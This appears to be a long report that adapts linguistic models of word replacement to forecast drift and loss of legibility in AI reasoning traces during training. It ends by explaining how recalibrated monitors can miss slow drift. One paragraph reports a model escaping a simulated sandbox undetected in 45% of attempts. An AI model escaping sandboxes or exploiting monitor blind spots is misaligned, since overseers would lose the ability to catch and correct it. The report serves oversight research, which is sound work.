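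Tests within single languages also give weaker results. *The role of frequency of use in lexical change* compares 1,147 pairs of Latin and Spanish words and 1,231 pairs from classical and modern Greek. The researchers graded each pair on a six-point scale, from regular sound change to borrowing from another language. Frequent words had changed less, but the correlation was weak. The scale counts kinds of change that Pagel and colleagues ignored, so both results can be right. In *Usage frequency and lexical class determine the evolution of kinship terms*, Rácz, Passmore and colleagues studied terms for ten categories of relative in 47 Indo-European languages and found that frequency also mattered there, along with the class of word.

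### The decay of irregular verbs

English verbs provide the clearest numbers. Many Old English verbs had irregular past tenses, and some of them, including "help", "laugh" and "walk", later took the regular "-ed". *Quantifying the evolutionary dynamics of language* (Lieberman, Michel and colleagues, 2007) lists 177 irregular Old English verbs, taken from grammar books, that survive in modern English. It sorts them by frequency, measured as a share of all verb uses in a modern collection of 17.9 million words.

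| Share of all verb uses | Irregular in Old English (about 800) | Middle English (about 1200) | Today | Half-life in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 38,800 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 14,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 37 | 37 | 33 | 5,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 65 | 57 | 37 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 29 | 14 | 700 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 300 |

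The two longest half-lives are extrapolations, since no verb in those groups has become regular. The two most common verbs are "be" and "have", and "slink" is the only verb in the rarest group that is still irregular.

Lieberman and colleagues concluded that a verb's half-life is proportional to the square root of its frequency. Take one verb that makes up 1 in 2,000 verb uses and has a half-life of 2,000 years, and another that is a hundred times rarer. The square root of 100 is 10, so the rarer verb has a half-life of 200 years. After 1,200 years, the chances that each is still irregular are

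common verb: 2^(−1200/2000) = 66%

rare verb: 2^(−1200/200) = 1.6%

The half-lives in the table rise a little more slowly than this rule implies. They grow 18-fold as frequency increases 1,000-fold, while an exact square root would give 32-fold. Some of the gap may come from where the verbs fall within each frequency group.

By the counts above, English lost irregular verbs at a steady pace, a little under 5% of those remaining per century both before and after 1200, despite the Norman Conquest and the printing press. That pace should now slow, because the remaining verbs are mostly common ones. Lieberman and colleagues predict that 83 of today's 98 will still be irregular in 2500, a loss of about 3% per century. They expect "wed" to become regular next.

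These results have two weaknesses. The list leaves out verbs that disappeared from English, and the frequencies are modern. The second weakness is probably minor, because Lieberman and colleagues checked 50 verbs against Middle English texts and found that only five had changed in frequency by more than a factor of ten.

More seriously, the steady pace may have been peculiar to English. *Quantifying the evolutionary dynamics of German verbs* reports that German verbs seldom became regular until the Early Modern period, when the change sped up dramatically. Frequency clearly mattered in German too, but so did the group of similar verbs a verb belonged to. Frequency therefore helps predict which verbs will change first, but the pace for the whole language can shift without any change in frequency.

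Even in English, verbs don't only change from irregular to regular. *Internal and External Dynamics in Language*, a study of 160 years of American English, found that the number of irregular verbs stayed roughly constant. The share of regular verbs grew because many new verbs entered the language, nearly all of them regular. This is compatible with the forecast for 2500, which implies that only about five irregular verbs become regular in 160 years. A few regular verbs becoming irregular could offset these losses.

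### Bursts when languages split

Sudden changes in pace could also come from languages splitting. Quentin Atkinson, Mark Pagel and colleagues (2008), in *Languages Evolve in Punctuational Bursts*, tested this on the Bantu, Indo-European and Austronesian families. All the living languages in a family have had the same amount of time to change since their common ancestor, so if change depended only on time, the number of splits in a language's ancestry should make no difference. In all three families, languages with more splits in their ancestry had changed more. Atkinson and colleagues estimated that bursts at splits accounted for between 10% and 33% of the differences in vocabulary.

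One explanation is that a new community changes its speech to set itself apart from its neighbours. Another is that a settlement has few founders, whose habits may differ from those of the population they left. The change in speech could also come first and cause the groups to drift apart socially.

This test can mislead because researchers can detect more of the changes in a family's history when more of its branches survive, so a lineage with more recorded splits may only seem to have changed more. Jäger (2018), in *Global-scale phylogenetic linguistic inference from lexical resources*, applied a correction for this to 66 language families, using word lists of 40 meanings and a program's estimates of which words were related. Of the 43 families that passed the check, only the seven largest showed a significant link between more splits and more change, and none showed a significant link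 in the opposite direction. The smaller families may have no bursts of change, or they may have too few languages for researchers to detect them.

*New evidence from linguistic phylogenetics identifies limits to punctuational change* (Holman and Wichmann, 2016) reproduced the original result but found no bursts when using an automated measure of how much languages differ and a much larger data set. Languages in parts of the tree with more splits were no further from an outside language than those in parts with fewer. Jäger's data were also automated, so automation alone can't explain the disagreement. It more likely comes from how the researchers measured change. The studies that found bursts used branch lengths from a reconstructed tree, while Holman and Wichmann compared languages directly with an outside language. Evidence that depends on reconstructing a tree is less secure, because an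 error in the tree affects both the number of splits and the amount of change.

A newer method estimates the tree and the bursts together. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, write the amount of change along a branch as

change = rate × time + burst

They applied this to Heggarty and colleagues' Indo-European word lists and attributed 24% of all change to bursts. The average burst at a split added about 0.0012 changes per set of cognates, as much as about 130 years of gradual change at the estimated rate of 0.0095 per thousand years. For a language 5,000 years from its ancestor, ten splits would supply about 20% of the total change and four splits about 9%.

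Douglas and colleagues also allowed for splits whose other branch died out without leaving any record, and estimated about 190 of them. These hidden splits can make a lineage seem to change quickly for no visible reason. In their simulations, a model without bursts overestimated the time along the branches by 16%. But for Indo-European, adding bursts raised the family's estimated age only from about 7,600 to 7,800 years, well within the uncertainty of either figure.

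### When the word stays and its meaning moves

Counts of replaced words miss a change like that of "broadcast", which meant scattering seed before it meant transmitting radio signals. To detect such shifts, linguists use word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes for a word from the other words that tend to appear near it. The numbers give a direction in a space with, typically, hundreds of dimensions, and words that occur in similar company point in similar directions. Linguists measure the difference between two directions by

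cosine distance = 1 − cos(angle between them)

which is 0 for the same direction and 1 for directions at right angles.

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, built word embeddings for each decade from six collections of English, French, German and Chinese texts. The English, French and German collections covered about two centuries and the Chinese one five decades. The orientation of each decade's embedding space is arbitrary, so they rotated it to match the next decade's as closely as possible. They treated any remaining distance between a word's old and new positions as a change in its meaning.

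Under the proposed law of conformity, common words change meaning more slowly, at a rate proportional to a negative power of their frequency. Under the proposed law of innovation, words with several meanings change faster than equally frequent words with fewer.

Hamilton and colleagues tested three ways of building embeddings against 28 known shifts, and the best method got the direction right every time on their largest English collection. They also ran a harder test, which was to find shifts without knowing them in advance. Of the ten English words that the best method ranked as most changed between the 1900s and the 1990s, seven had genuinely changed, compared with four of ten for a second method, SVD. Two of SVD's errors were "special" and "cover", which had moved only because some book covers in the collection carried advertisements. According to *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic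 shifts* (2018), a survey of the field, Hamilton and colleagues used SVD to derive their laws.

Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman raised the most serious objection in *Outta Control* (2017). They argued that a real law of change should show up in historical texts but disappear, or at least weaken, in a control where no change can have happened. One way to make such a control is to shuffle texts from all decades and divide them into false decades. In their controls, rare words still seemed to change more than common ones, so the law of conformity was largely a product of the method. The law of innovation was mostly a side effect of word frequency.

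Sampling error alone can make rare words seem to change faster. Suppose "river" appears near "bank" in 20% of the uses of "bank", and this never changes. The measured share will typically be off by 5.7 percentage points in a sample of 50 uses, and by 0.57 in a sample of 5,000. A word that is a hundred times rarer will seem to change ten times as much from decade to decade. The verb result follows the same square-root pattern but doesn't have this flaw, since a grammar book records whether the past tense was "holp" or "helped".

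In a 2015 study reprinted in a doctoral thesis (Dubossarsky, 2018), Dubossarsky and others grouped 7,000 English words into clusters of related meaning. Words near the centre of a cluster, such as "sword" among weapons, changed less over the following decade than words at the edge, such as "dagger". The correlation between distance from the centre and amount of change was above 0.3. When Dubossarsky and colleagues later tested this proposed law with proper controls, the effect survived but was much smaller.

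Other proposed laws describe how a word's meaning changes over time. *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) lists one by Eger and Mehler, who found that a word's similarity to its former self declines linearly. The survey also notes that a meaning can move away and come back, so comparing only the first and last dates may miss a large change in between. None of these laws is yet secure enough to predict how fast a particular word's meaning will change.

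### Chance or preference

A new form can spread without anyone preferring it. Suppose people use the past tense of "sneak" 100 times in some period, and 10 of those are "snuck". In the next period, each speaker copies a past tense heard at random from the previous one. The expected number of "snuck" is still 10, but the actual number will typically be about 3 higher or lower, and the next period starts from there. In general, with N uses and a share p for the new form, the typical random movement in the share is

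√( p(1 − p) / N )

Linguists call this random drift, a term from genetics. The new form's share rises and falls, sometimes barely changing for long periods, until one form disappears. The new form's chance of replacing the old one equals its current share, here 10%.

If speakers prefer the new form, even slightly, its odds against the old one tend to grow by a constant factor. Its share then follows an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends and steep in the middle. Biologists call this selection. *The natural selection of words* recounts that Darwin thought words underwent it too, although he never worked out the details.

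Real records are noisy, and drift can produce a rise that looks like an S-curve. Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, therefore borrowed a statistical test from genetics. It takes each change in a form's share, from p₁ at time t₁ to p₂ at time t₂, and divides it by a measure of how much change chance would produce:

Y = (p₂ − p₁) / √( 2 p₁(1 − p₁)(t₂ − t₁) )

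A rise from 50% to 60% in ten years gives a Y of 0.045, while a rise from 10% to 20% gives 0.075. The second value is larger because random copying changes a share less when one form is rare. The Y values should average zero under drift alone. If their average is further from zero than chance can explain, the test indicates selection.

Newberry and colleagues tested 36 American English verbs that had two competing past tenses, and could rule out random drift for six. Four of the six were moving towards the irregular form, including "dove" and "snuck", against the general trend that Lieberman and colleagues had found. Newberry and colleagues suggest that rhyme may explain some of these. For instance, "drove" became more common as car use grew, which could have made "dove" sound natural. They also studied how "do" entered English questions and negatives, as in "I do not know" for "I know not".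 Its early rise in questions was consistent with drift, while its later spread to negative statements showed selection.

At the usual 5% threshold, a test of 36 verbs should give about two false positives, so one or two of the six may be mistakes. The other 30 verbs are not proven cases of drift, since the test can easily miss weak selection in a short or noisy record. Karjus, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, found that the result for a given word can also depend on whether the researcher groups the texts into periods of, say, ten years or twenty. The test also becomes unreliable when a form goes from rare to dominant within very few periods. The result for any single verb therefore deserves little confidence unless it holds under several groupings.

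Newberry and colleagues proposed drift as a possible reason why rare words change more. Random fluctuations are larger for words that are used less, so if two forms already compete on equal terms, one will usually win sooner for a rare verb than for a common one. But this doesn't fully explain the frequency effect, because speakers also have more opportunities to invent alternatives to a common word. If every use carries the same small chance of an innovation, a word used a hundred times as often produces a hundred times as many rivals, each with a hundredth of the chance of taking over. These effects cancel, so drift alone would replace common and rare words at the same rate. The observed pattern also requires speakers either to innovate more often per use with rare words, perhaps because they forget the inherited form, or to resist new forms of common ones. Pagel and colleagues considered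 their results consistent with this kind of selection.

### What holds a language in place

Human languages change little within a lifetime. If a language keeps 86% of the words on a 100-word list every thousand years, a grandparent and grandchild born 60 years apart would differ in about one of those words.

Part of the reason is that speakers need others to understand them. Someone who invents a new word for "water" gains nothing until other people adopt it, and has to explain it in the meantime. This pressure to keep existing words is strongest for words that everyone uses with everyone else. The need to be understood can also remove words that cause confusion. The old insult "quean", for a disreputable woman, sounded much like "queen" and has almost vanished. The linguist Dwight Bolinger thought it disappeared because people expect words that sound alike to have similar meanings. The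 risk of seeming to insult the queen probably contributed too.

Children also learn their language from people who already speak it. They hear "went" so often that they rarely still say "goed" as adults, but they may grow up without hearing the past tense of "shrive", and will then form it by the regular rule. Lieberman and colleagues mention the usual explanation for why rare irregular verbs disappear, which is that people learn them less readily and forget them sooner. Because children hear many speakers, one adult's odd habits have little influence on them.

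Both restraints work only within a community whose members talk to each other. After a group moves away, its members still have to understand one another, but they no longer have to understand the people they left behind, and their children learn only from the new group. Nothing then keeps the two forms of speech similar, so a change that would once have died out can become permanent in one of them.

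## Applying word-replacement models to training checkpoints

Forecasters can apply the formulas from glottochronology to checkpoints without changing the algebra. They count how many expressions a model has kept since the last checkpoint, calculate a replacement rate and project it forward. But the assumptions behind the formulas transfer much less well, and with only a few checkpoints the margin of error is so wide that the forecast rules out almost nothing. This report constructed the procedure below from the linguists' methods, and the figures in its examples are illustrative.

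### Choosing a clock

Linguists measure language change against calendar time, but change during a training run can be measured against several quantities. The obvious one is the number of training steps, or updates to the weights. Developers usually plan the number of steps in advance, so a forecast for step 10,000 refers to a known point in the run.

Some training steps change a model much more than others. Sullivan and Koller measured less drift in Gemma than in Llama, and they attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy. When a model fails nearly every attempt, GRPO has few successes to learn from, so the weights change little. A thousand steps on tasks far too hard for the model may change its wording less than a hundred steps on tasks it is just beginning to solve.

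Measuring training time in tokens instead of steps accounts for differences in batch size. But if traces grow from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens during a run, each step counts as twice as much time at the end as at the start, whether or not it changes the wording more.

Using reward gained as the clock makes sense if drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour, as Sullivan and Koller propose. The forecast can differ greatly from one based on the step clock. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 40% to 60% over the first thousand steps while it replaces 10 of 100 expressions, and its developers expect only 4 more points from the next thousand steps. By the step clock, the model should replace another tenth of the remaining 90 expressions, or 9. By the reward clock, only a fifth as much time will pass, so it should replace about 2. Drift should also stop by the reward clock when accuracy levels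 off, although wording that changes by chance could keep changing.

The KL divergence between a checkpoint and the starting model, averaged over the task's prompts, measures how far training has moved the model more directly than training time does. Using it in place of training time is partly circular, because new wording is one source of the divergence. The forecaster would also have to predict the divergence before predicting the wording.

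Training steps are the best unit for the forecast because they are the only one of these quantities the developers control. It still makes sense to record the others and see which gave the steadiest replacement rate in earlier runs.

### A list of things that traces have to express

Swadesh chose meanings that people everywhere need to express. The equivalent for reasoning traces is a list of functions that come up in almost any task, such as announcing a check, marking a doubt, drawing a conclusion or referring to the user. For each function, the forecaster records the model's usual expression at every checkpoint. Part of such a record might look like this:

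| Function | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a check | "let me check" | "let me check" | Kept |
| Mark a doubt | "I'm not sure" | "unclear" | Replaced |
| Draw a conclusion | "so" | "therefore" | Replaced |
| Refer to the person asking | "the user" | "the user" | Kept |
| Refer to the grader | "the grader" | "the librarian" | Replaced |

Readers can still follow a trace when "therefore" replaces "so", but the replacement "the librarian" seriously misleads them. The list of replacements therefore measures how much the wording has changed, not how legible it is. To forecast legibility, we also need to estimate how many of the new expressions the chosen reader fails to understand, and two or three replacements are far too few for that.

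How hard a replaced word is to understand will depend on the reader. Sullivan and Koller reproduce an example of "Claudish" (the nickname for the style of Anthropic's Claude models) in which "only owners can land" means that only owners can merge code. Many programmers already use "land" this way and would hardly notice it, but a reader from another field might not understand it.

Whoever labels the traces has to identify each function by what a passage does, because a search for the word "check" would miss passages where the model now writes "marinade" instead. The prompts need to elicit every function on the list at every checkpoint. For instance, problems with contradictory information should reliably elicit expressions of doubt. The sampling temperature and server settings must also stay the same across checkpoints.

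Near ties can also cause false replacements. If a model uses "let me check" for 52% of its checks and "verify" for 48%, "verify" will appear more often in about a quarter of samples of 200 uses. The forecaster could require a new expression to lead at two successive checkpoints before counting it. Recording each expression's share would be better still, because it would reveal a fall from 90% to 60%, which is a warning even though the leader hasn't changed.

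### From one reading to a forecast

Suppose the forecaster compares checkpoints 200 steps apart and finds that the model has kept 98 of 100 expressions. The replacement rate is

λ = −ln(0.98) = 0.0202 per interval

and the expected share of the original expressions after k intervals is

exp(−λk) = 0.98^k

If a model's reasoning traces lose 2% of their remaining original words every 200 training steps, 36% of those words are left after 10,000 steps. At Swadesh's rate, a human language would take about 6,700 years to lose the same share of its basic words.

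But the rate is estimated from only two replacements. If every expression has the same independent chance of surviving an interval, 98 survivors out of 100 are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true chance anywhere from 93.0% to 99.76%. After 50 intervals, 3% of the list would remain at the lower chance and 89% at the higher one. The range is wider for a shorter list of 40 functions with one replacement, where anywhere from under 1% to 97% would remain after the same 50 intervals.

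More checkpoints make the forecast much more precise. If 82 of the 100 expressions survive ten intervals, the range for the share surviving at interval 50 narrows to between 21% and 56%. Serva's error margins for a list of 207 words shrink in the same way, from 49% of the age for a split 300 years ago to 18% for one 6,000 years ago.

These margins still assume that every expression has the same replacement rate. Suppose instead that half of the list is unstable, with a 4% chance of replacement per interval, and the other half is nearly fixed, with a chance of 0.02%. The expected share is then

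½ × 0.96^k + ½ × 0.9998^k

| Intervals | Same rate for every expression | Half unstable, half nearly fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 83% |
| 25 | 60% | 68% |
| 50 | 36% | 56% |
| 100 | 13% | 50% |

The first reading is the same for both lists. After ten intervals they differ by only one expression, far less than the chance variation. They begin to separate around interval 25, halfway through the 50-interval forecast period.

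Developers could tell sooner whether all the expressions share one replacement rate by training the same starting model five times, with different random seeds, and following each run for ten intervals. If the rate is shared, about 36 of the 100 expressions should survive in all five runs. If half are unstable, about 56 should. That gap is about four times the chance variation, so five short runs can distinguish the two cases, although one can't. The method works even if each run drifts in its own direction, as long as the same functions tend to lose their old wording.

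### A rate that doesn't stay constant

There are many reasons to doubt that words are replaced at a constant rate during training. Developers often reduce the update size towards the end of a run, which should slow every kind of change. Early changes can also speed up later ones. In the Ukrainian run described earlier, a word list fitted to the first hundred steps would have shown almost no loss, then lost nearly all its words soon afterwards.

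That run also breaks the assumption that expressions change independently. One set of weights produces every word in a trace, so an update that favours clipped notes or another language can alter dozens of expressions at once. If the average correlation between replacements is ρ, a list of M expressions is worth only

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 expressions and a correlation of just 0.05, that is about 17. The true margins of error would then be more than twice as wide as the ones above, which were already wide.

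Changes in the training recipe resemble the bursts of change that some linguists find when languages split. The formula that Douglas and colleagues use for a branch of a language family, rate × time + burst, fits this case well. Suppose the usual 2% loss per interval continues for 50 intervals, but two recipe changes each replace a further 20% of the surviving expressions. Then 23% of the original expressions survive, instead of 36% without the recipe changes. Each recipe change replaces about the same share of expressions as 11 ordinary intervals.

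Overlooking a burst also makes the estimated rate wrong. If a burst happens during the first ten intervals and the forecaster treats it as ordinary drift, the projection for interval 50 will be 12%. The correct projection is 29% if no more bursts follow.

Developers have an advantage over linguists because they know when the training recipe will change. They can use the same training stage in earlier models to estimate how large the resulting burst of drift is likely to be. But the effect of o3's safety training would still have surprised them.

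### Reward instead of speakers

Human languages change more slowly because speakers need to be understood. That pressure is much weaker in RLVR, where only the model that writes a trace needs to understand it. Other influences still slow the drift, mainly supervised training and habits carried over from readable answers, but their strength depends on the developer. A forecaster therefore can't use Swadesh's rate for human languages, or even the rate from another company's model.

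A new word can spread by luck or because attempts that use it earn more reward, and the two causes lead to very different forecasts. Suppose a model uses "marinade" to introduce 10% of its checks. If only luck is involved, the word's expected share stays at 10%. If reward doubles the word's odds at every interval, its share reaches 78% after five intervals. It isn't possible to tell from a single checkpoint which is happening.

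A developer could find out by comparing the rewards for attempts that use each wording, which linguists can't do for speakers in the past. Suppose attempts containing "marinade" succeed 52% of the time and attempts with the ordinary wording succeed 50% of the time. In an idealised round of training that kept only the successes, the odds of "marinade" would grow by a factor of 0.52/0.50, or 1.04. Its share would take 56 rounds to rise from 10% to 50%. Real updates are more gradual, so the forecaster would have to estimate how many are equivalent to one round.

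Detecting a difference between success rates of 52% and 50% in attempts with and without the word takes about 25,000 attempts if a tenth of them contain it, which is manageable in a large run. The attempts compared must be at the same prompt, because the word might turn up more often on easy problems. Editing traces gives a cleaner test. If replacing "marinade" with "check" in the middle of a trace makes the model fail more often, the word helps the model succeed, and reward is likely to preserve it.

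The rule that common words last longer may not hold either. Each time a model uses an expression in training, an update can raise or lower that expression's probability, so common expressions could change faster. Reward can also make a word common. The frequency of "wait" more than tripled during one OLMo-3 run, and a forecaster who measured it at the peak might have mistaken a recent habit for a long-established one. The sensible approach is to measure frequency in the starting model, before any reward, and check whether it predicts which expressions survive.

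Changes of meaning are harder to handle. The list contains the words used for each function, so "the librarian" appears as a new word for the grader if the grader is on the list. If the grader isn't on the list, and the model starts calling the grader "the user" while still using that term for the person asking, the record doesn't change.

A second list could instead start with a fixed set of words and give what each one refers to in a sample of traces. The o3 study showed that working out these meanings is slow. In a LessWrong post, Jordan Taylor of the UK AI Security Institute recommends examining the model's internal activity to see whether its concepts change during reinforcement learning. That might reveal a shift in meaning even if the word and its frequency stayed the same.

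### Simpler forecasts

The constant-rate model has to outperform cheaper methods to be worth using. From the same first reading of 98 out of 100, four simple rules give the following forecasts for interval 50:

| Forecast | Rule | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The current expressions all survive | 98% |
| Straight line | The model replaces 2 more per interval | 0% |
| Constant rate | The model replaces 2% of the remainder per interval | 36% |
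| Levelling off | Half the list is permanent and the rest loses 4% per interval | 56% |

A forecast of no change is hard to beat one checkpoint ahead, since it will typically be wrong about only two expressions in a hundred. Some evidence also supports it over longer periods. The Korean run with the easier problems barely changed between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning, although a model can remain monitorable after a large change in vocabulary.

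Over short periods, the straight line is as good as the constant rate. After five intervals, both predict that about 90 expressions will remain. By interval 50, the straight line's prediction is absurd. The theory borrowed from linguistics therefore only makes a practical difference in longer forecasts, where its assumptions are also most likely to fail.

A levelling-off curve suits a list with some permanent entries. If f is the permanent share,

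share left = f + (1 − f) × exp(−kt)

Early checkpoints are almost no help in estimating f, the permanent share of the list. Lists with no permanent entries, half permanent entries and four-fifths permanent entries can all give a first reading of 98%. After five intervals they stand at 90%, 91% and 92%, and after 50 they stand at 36%, 56% and 80%. A forecaster can't estimate f until the curve has visibly begun to bend.

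Forecasters can use change detection to find when an old rate stops applying. One common method keeps a running total. If the usual loss is about two expressions per interval, the forecaster subtracts four from each interval's loss and adds the result to the total, resetting the total to zero if it is negative. The method raises an alarm when the total reaches six. Losses of 2, 3, 1, 9 and 8 give totals of 0, 0, 0, 5 and 9, so the alarm comes at the fifth interval.

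The alarm comes after the model has already replaced 23 expressions, so it is a warning rather than a forecast. It is still useful because the forecaster then knows to discard the old rate and estimate a new one. In the Ukrainian run, an alarm during the collapse would have been more useful than any curve fitted to the quiet period before it. A detector set to catch jumps is less useful for detecting a small, steady increase in the rate.

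Abrupt changes also occur between one released model and the next. 凤凰网 reports that in the UK institute's mathematics tests, without writing out their reasoning, earlier models could solve only problems that take a strong student up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take about 40 minutes. A smooth curve through the earlier models would probably have missed this nearly sevenfold jump. The result shows how badly extrapolation can fail for a closely related property, but it doesn't show that wording changes in jumps, because it compares separate models and concerns reasoning without words.

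Developers could also base forecasts on the causes of drift. Pachocki and others link training on text from other models to greater control over the trace. Developers know before a training stage begins whether it will include such text, so they could adjust a forecast of controllability before any checkpoint showed a change. Forecasting wording in the same way would require similar evidence about which parts of the training process change vocabulary.

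### What experts expect

Past checkpoints contain no information about unprecedented changes, such as a switch to an architecture that reasons without text, so forecasters have to rely on judgement for these. The most systematic source of such judgement is *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight of AI systems could get worse, and concludes that the foundations of that oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

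The report rates the likelihood and severity of these pathways. The ratings are the research team's own judgements, informed by the interviews. The team rated likelihood on a standard scale from British intelligence analysis, in which each verbal label stands for a range of probabilities. According to Taylor, "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. The highest severity rating means that the problem would substantially compromise a source of oversight and leave no clear fallback.

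These ratings are much easier to check than a vague warning, but their deadline is full automation, which has no known date. To compare a rating with a replacement rate, the forecaster has to assume one. A 65% chance is equivalent to about 4.3% per month if full automation is two years away, or about 1.7% per month if it is five years away. The assumed date matters more than the exact probability, since moving from one end of the "Likely" range to the other changes the two-year figure from 3.3% to 5.6%.

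The overall conclusion is firmer than any single rating because there are many pathways. Twenty independent pathways with a 10% chance each would give an 88% chance of at least one occurring. The real pathways are not independent, since further scaling of reinforcement learning would increase several of the risks together, so the same ratings would probably give a lower figure.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagreed about whether architectures with hidden internal reasoning will replace those that reason in text. If that happens, there will be no reasoning text left to check against a list of expressions. The experts also disagreed about how far models will develop concepts that humans don't have, which affects whether new words in a trace will have any plain-English translation.

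The December results suggest that the May report was, if anything, too optimistic, since some of the properties weakened faster than Taylor and colleagues had anticipated. In one test, a monitor saw only the model's actions and not its reasoning, a kind of monitoring the May report had described as a minimum level of oversight. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the most weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the institute tested a pre-release version without its safeguards.

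Other predictions are bolder but harder to score. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives "very high" chances that within a year, monitoring reasoning traces will no longer do the job developers now expect of it. The prediction has a clear deadline, but it includes no number to compare with the outcome, and there is no agreed test of whether monitoring has failed.

Judgement is most useful when it supplies what the statistical model lacks. Suppose the word list and reader tests suggest a 90% chance that a reader will still follow most traces after the next 2,000 steps, provided the recipe stays the same. An expert who knows the developer's plans puts the chance of a major change at 10%, and thinks that the traces would then have only a 20% chance of remaining readable. The combined forecast is

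0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

Writing it this way also makes it possible to find out later whether the curve or the expert was wrong.

### A back-test

A back-test applies a forecasting method to a run that has already finished, while hiding the later checkpoints from the forecaster. Suppose a run has 60 checkpoints. The forecaster fits each model to the first 20 and predicts the state of the list at checkpoints 21, 25, 40 and 60, then does the same from checkpoints 30 and 40. The prompts, the list of functions, the rule for counting a replacement and the choice of reader have to be final before anyone looks at the later traces, because otherwise it is too easy to drop awkward functions from the list after seeing what happened to them.

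The forecasts should give a probability for each expression, because errors on individual expressions can cancel out and leave the total correct. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the expression survives and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose 56 of the 100 expressions in the worked example's mixed list survive to interval 50.

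| Probability of survival given to each expression | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No change: 100% | 0.44 |
| Constant rate: 36% | 0.29 |
| Even odds: 50% | 0.25 |
| Separate rates: 99% for the stable half, 13% for the rest | 0.06 |

The constant-rate forecast does worse than giving every expression even odds, although it matched the first reading perfectly. Knowing which expressions are unstable improves the forecast greatly. One way to identify them without using data from the run being forecast is to estimate each expression's rate from four runs and test the forecast on a fifth.

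The sample size is the number of runs, not the number of checkpoints, because an expression that has disappeared by checkpoint 40 will usually still be missing at checkpoint 41. If the replacement model and the no-change forecast were equally likely to win each run, the replacement model would have a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five. The runs should also cover more than one recipe, since a method that works across five seeds of the same recipe may fail when a developer changes the temperature or the mix of problems.

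The researchers would then have to show that the list is related to legibility. To test this, they should have a fixed reader attempt a task at each held-out checkpoint, such as guessing the answer from part of the trace. If the reader does just as well after the model has replaced 60 expressions as after 10, even a perfect forecast of vocabulary would not help a monitor.

### Which checkpoints outsiders can use

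OLMo-3 is a good starting point because its checkpoints are public. Its use of "wait" rose and then fell during reinforcement learning, which is a fair challenge for any model that predicts steady word loss. But the test needs repeated runs, which a single series of checkpoints can't provide.

Researchers could get checkpoints by rerunning the school-arithmetic experiment, and the only change needed would be to save the weights at regular intervals. Sullivan and Koller published their code, and the three base models are small and openly available. Qwen would be a useful control because it showed almost no drift relative to supervised training, and its list should lose fewer expressions than the lists for Llama and Gemma.

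However, the task is very simple. Sullivan and Koller limited their models to 256 tokens per attempt, and a short arithmetic problem about the price of grooming a dog doesn't require a hundred different functions. They also acknowledge that their models' traces never became as illegible as those of some frontier models. A method could pass this back-test and still fail on a large model trained for weeks on programming.

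Outsiders can't run the test on the models that matter most because frontier developers rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and several show users only a summary of the trace. A word list made from summaries would mostly measure the vocabulary of the model that writes them. Even with its special access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could have measured only one interval and therefore estimated one very uncertain rate.

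Developers could run the back-test themselves and publish the scores without releasing any traces. Taylor and colleagues already recommend that risk assessments include projections of the properties that oversight depends on, so that a safety argument doesn't become invalid without anyone noticing. Outsiders would have more reason to trust such projections if a developer submitted them to an independent body before training the later checkpoints.

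## Why a monitor calibrated on the previous checkpoint can miss slow drift

Slow drift is hard to notice if developers keep recalibrating the monitor that reads the traces. They have good reasons to recalibrate it, but each time they do so on traces from the latest checkpoint, the drift so far becomes part of what counts as normal.

### Setting the threshold

A monitor usually gives each trace a score, and a person looks at the traces that score above a threshold. To calibrate the monitor, developers run it on a sample of ordinary traces and choose a threshold that few of them exceed. With 10,000 sample traces and a target of 1% false alarms, they set the threshold so that only 100 traces exceed it.

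The monitor's target flag rate depends on how much people have time to read. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that people at Anthropic read about thirty summaries a week from the monitoring of its internal coding agents. If those agents ran a hypothetical 100,000 sessions a week, the monitor could pass on only 3 in every 10,000.

A new checkpoint writes a little differently, so more of its harmless traces may exceed the old threshold. Resetting the threshold on a fresh sample from the new checkpoint brings false alarms back to the chosen rate, but it also redefines normal as whatever the new checkpoint usually writes.

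Suppose a monitor scores how odd each trace's wording is, with a threshold set to flag the oddest 1%. The scores follow a bell curve, and their average rises by 0.05 standard deviations per checkpoint, or two standard deviations after 40 checkpoints. The original threshold would then flag 37% of traces. If developers instead reset the threshold each time using the previous checkpoint's traces, it would flag only 1.1%. A trace odder than 99% of the others at the start would be odder than only 63% of them by checkpoint 40, and the recalibrated monitor would let it through.

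### Twenty points lost, half a point at a time

The same thing happens with an alarm for a whole checkpoint. Suppose a reader can follow 94% of the traces at the start, the share falls by 0.5 points per checkpoint, and the alarm needs a fall of 2 points. Ignoring sampling noise for now, the two ways of comparing give these results:

| Checkpoint | Traces the reader can follow | Fall since the previous checkpoint | Fall since the start |
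|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 93.0% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 92.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
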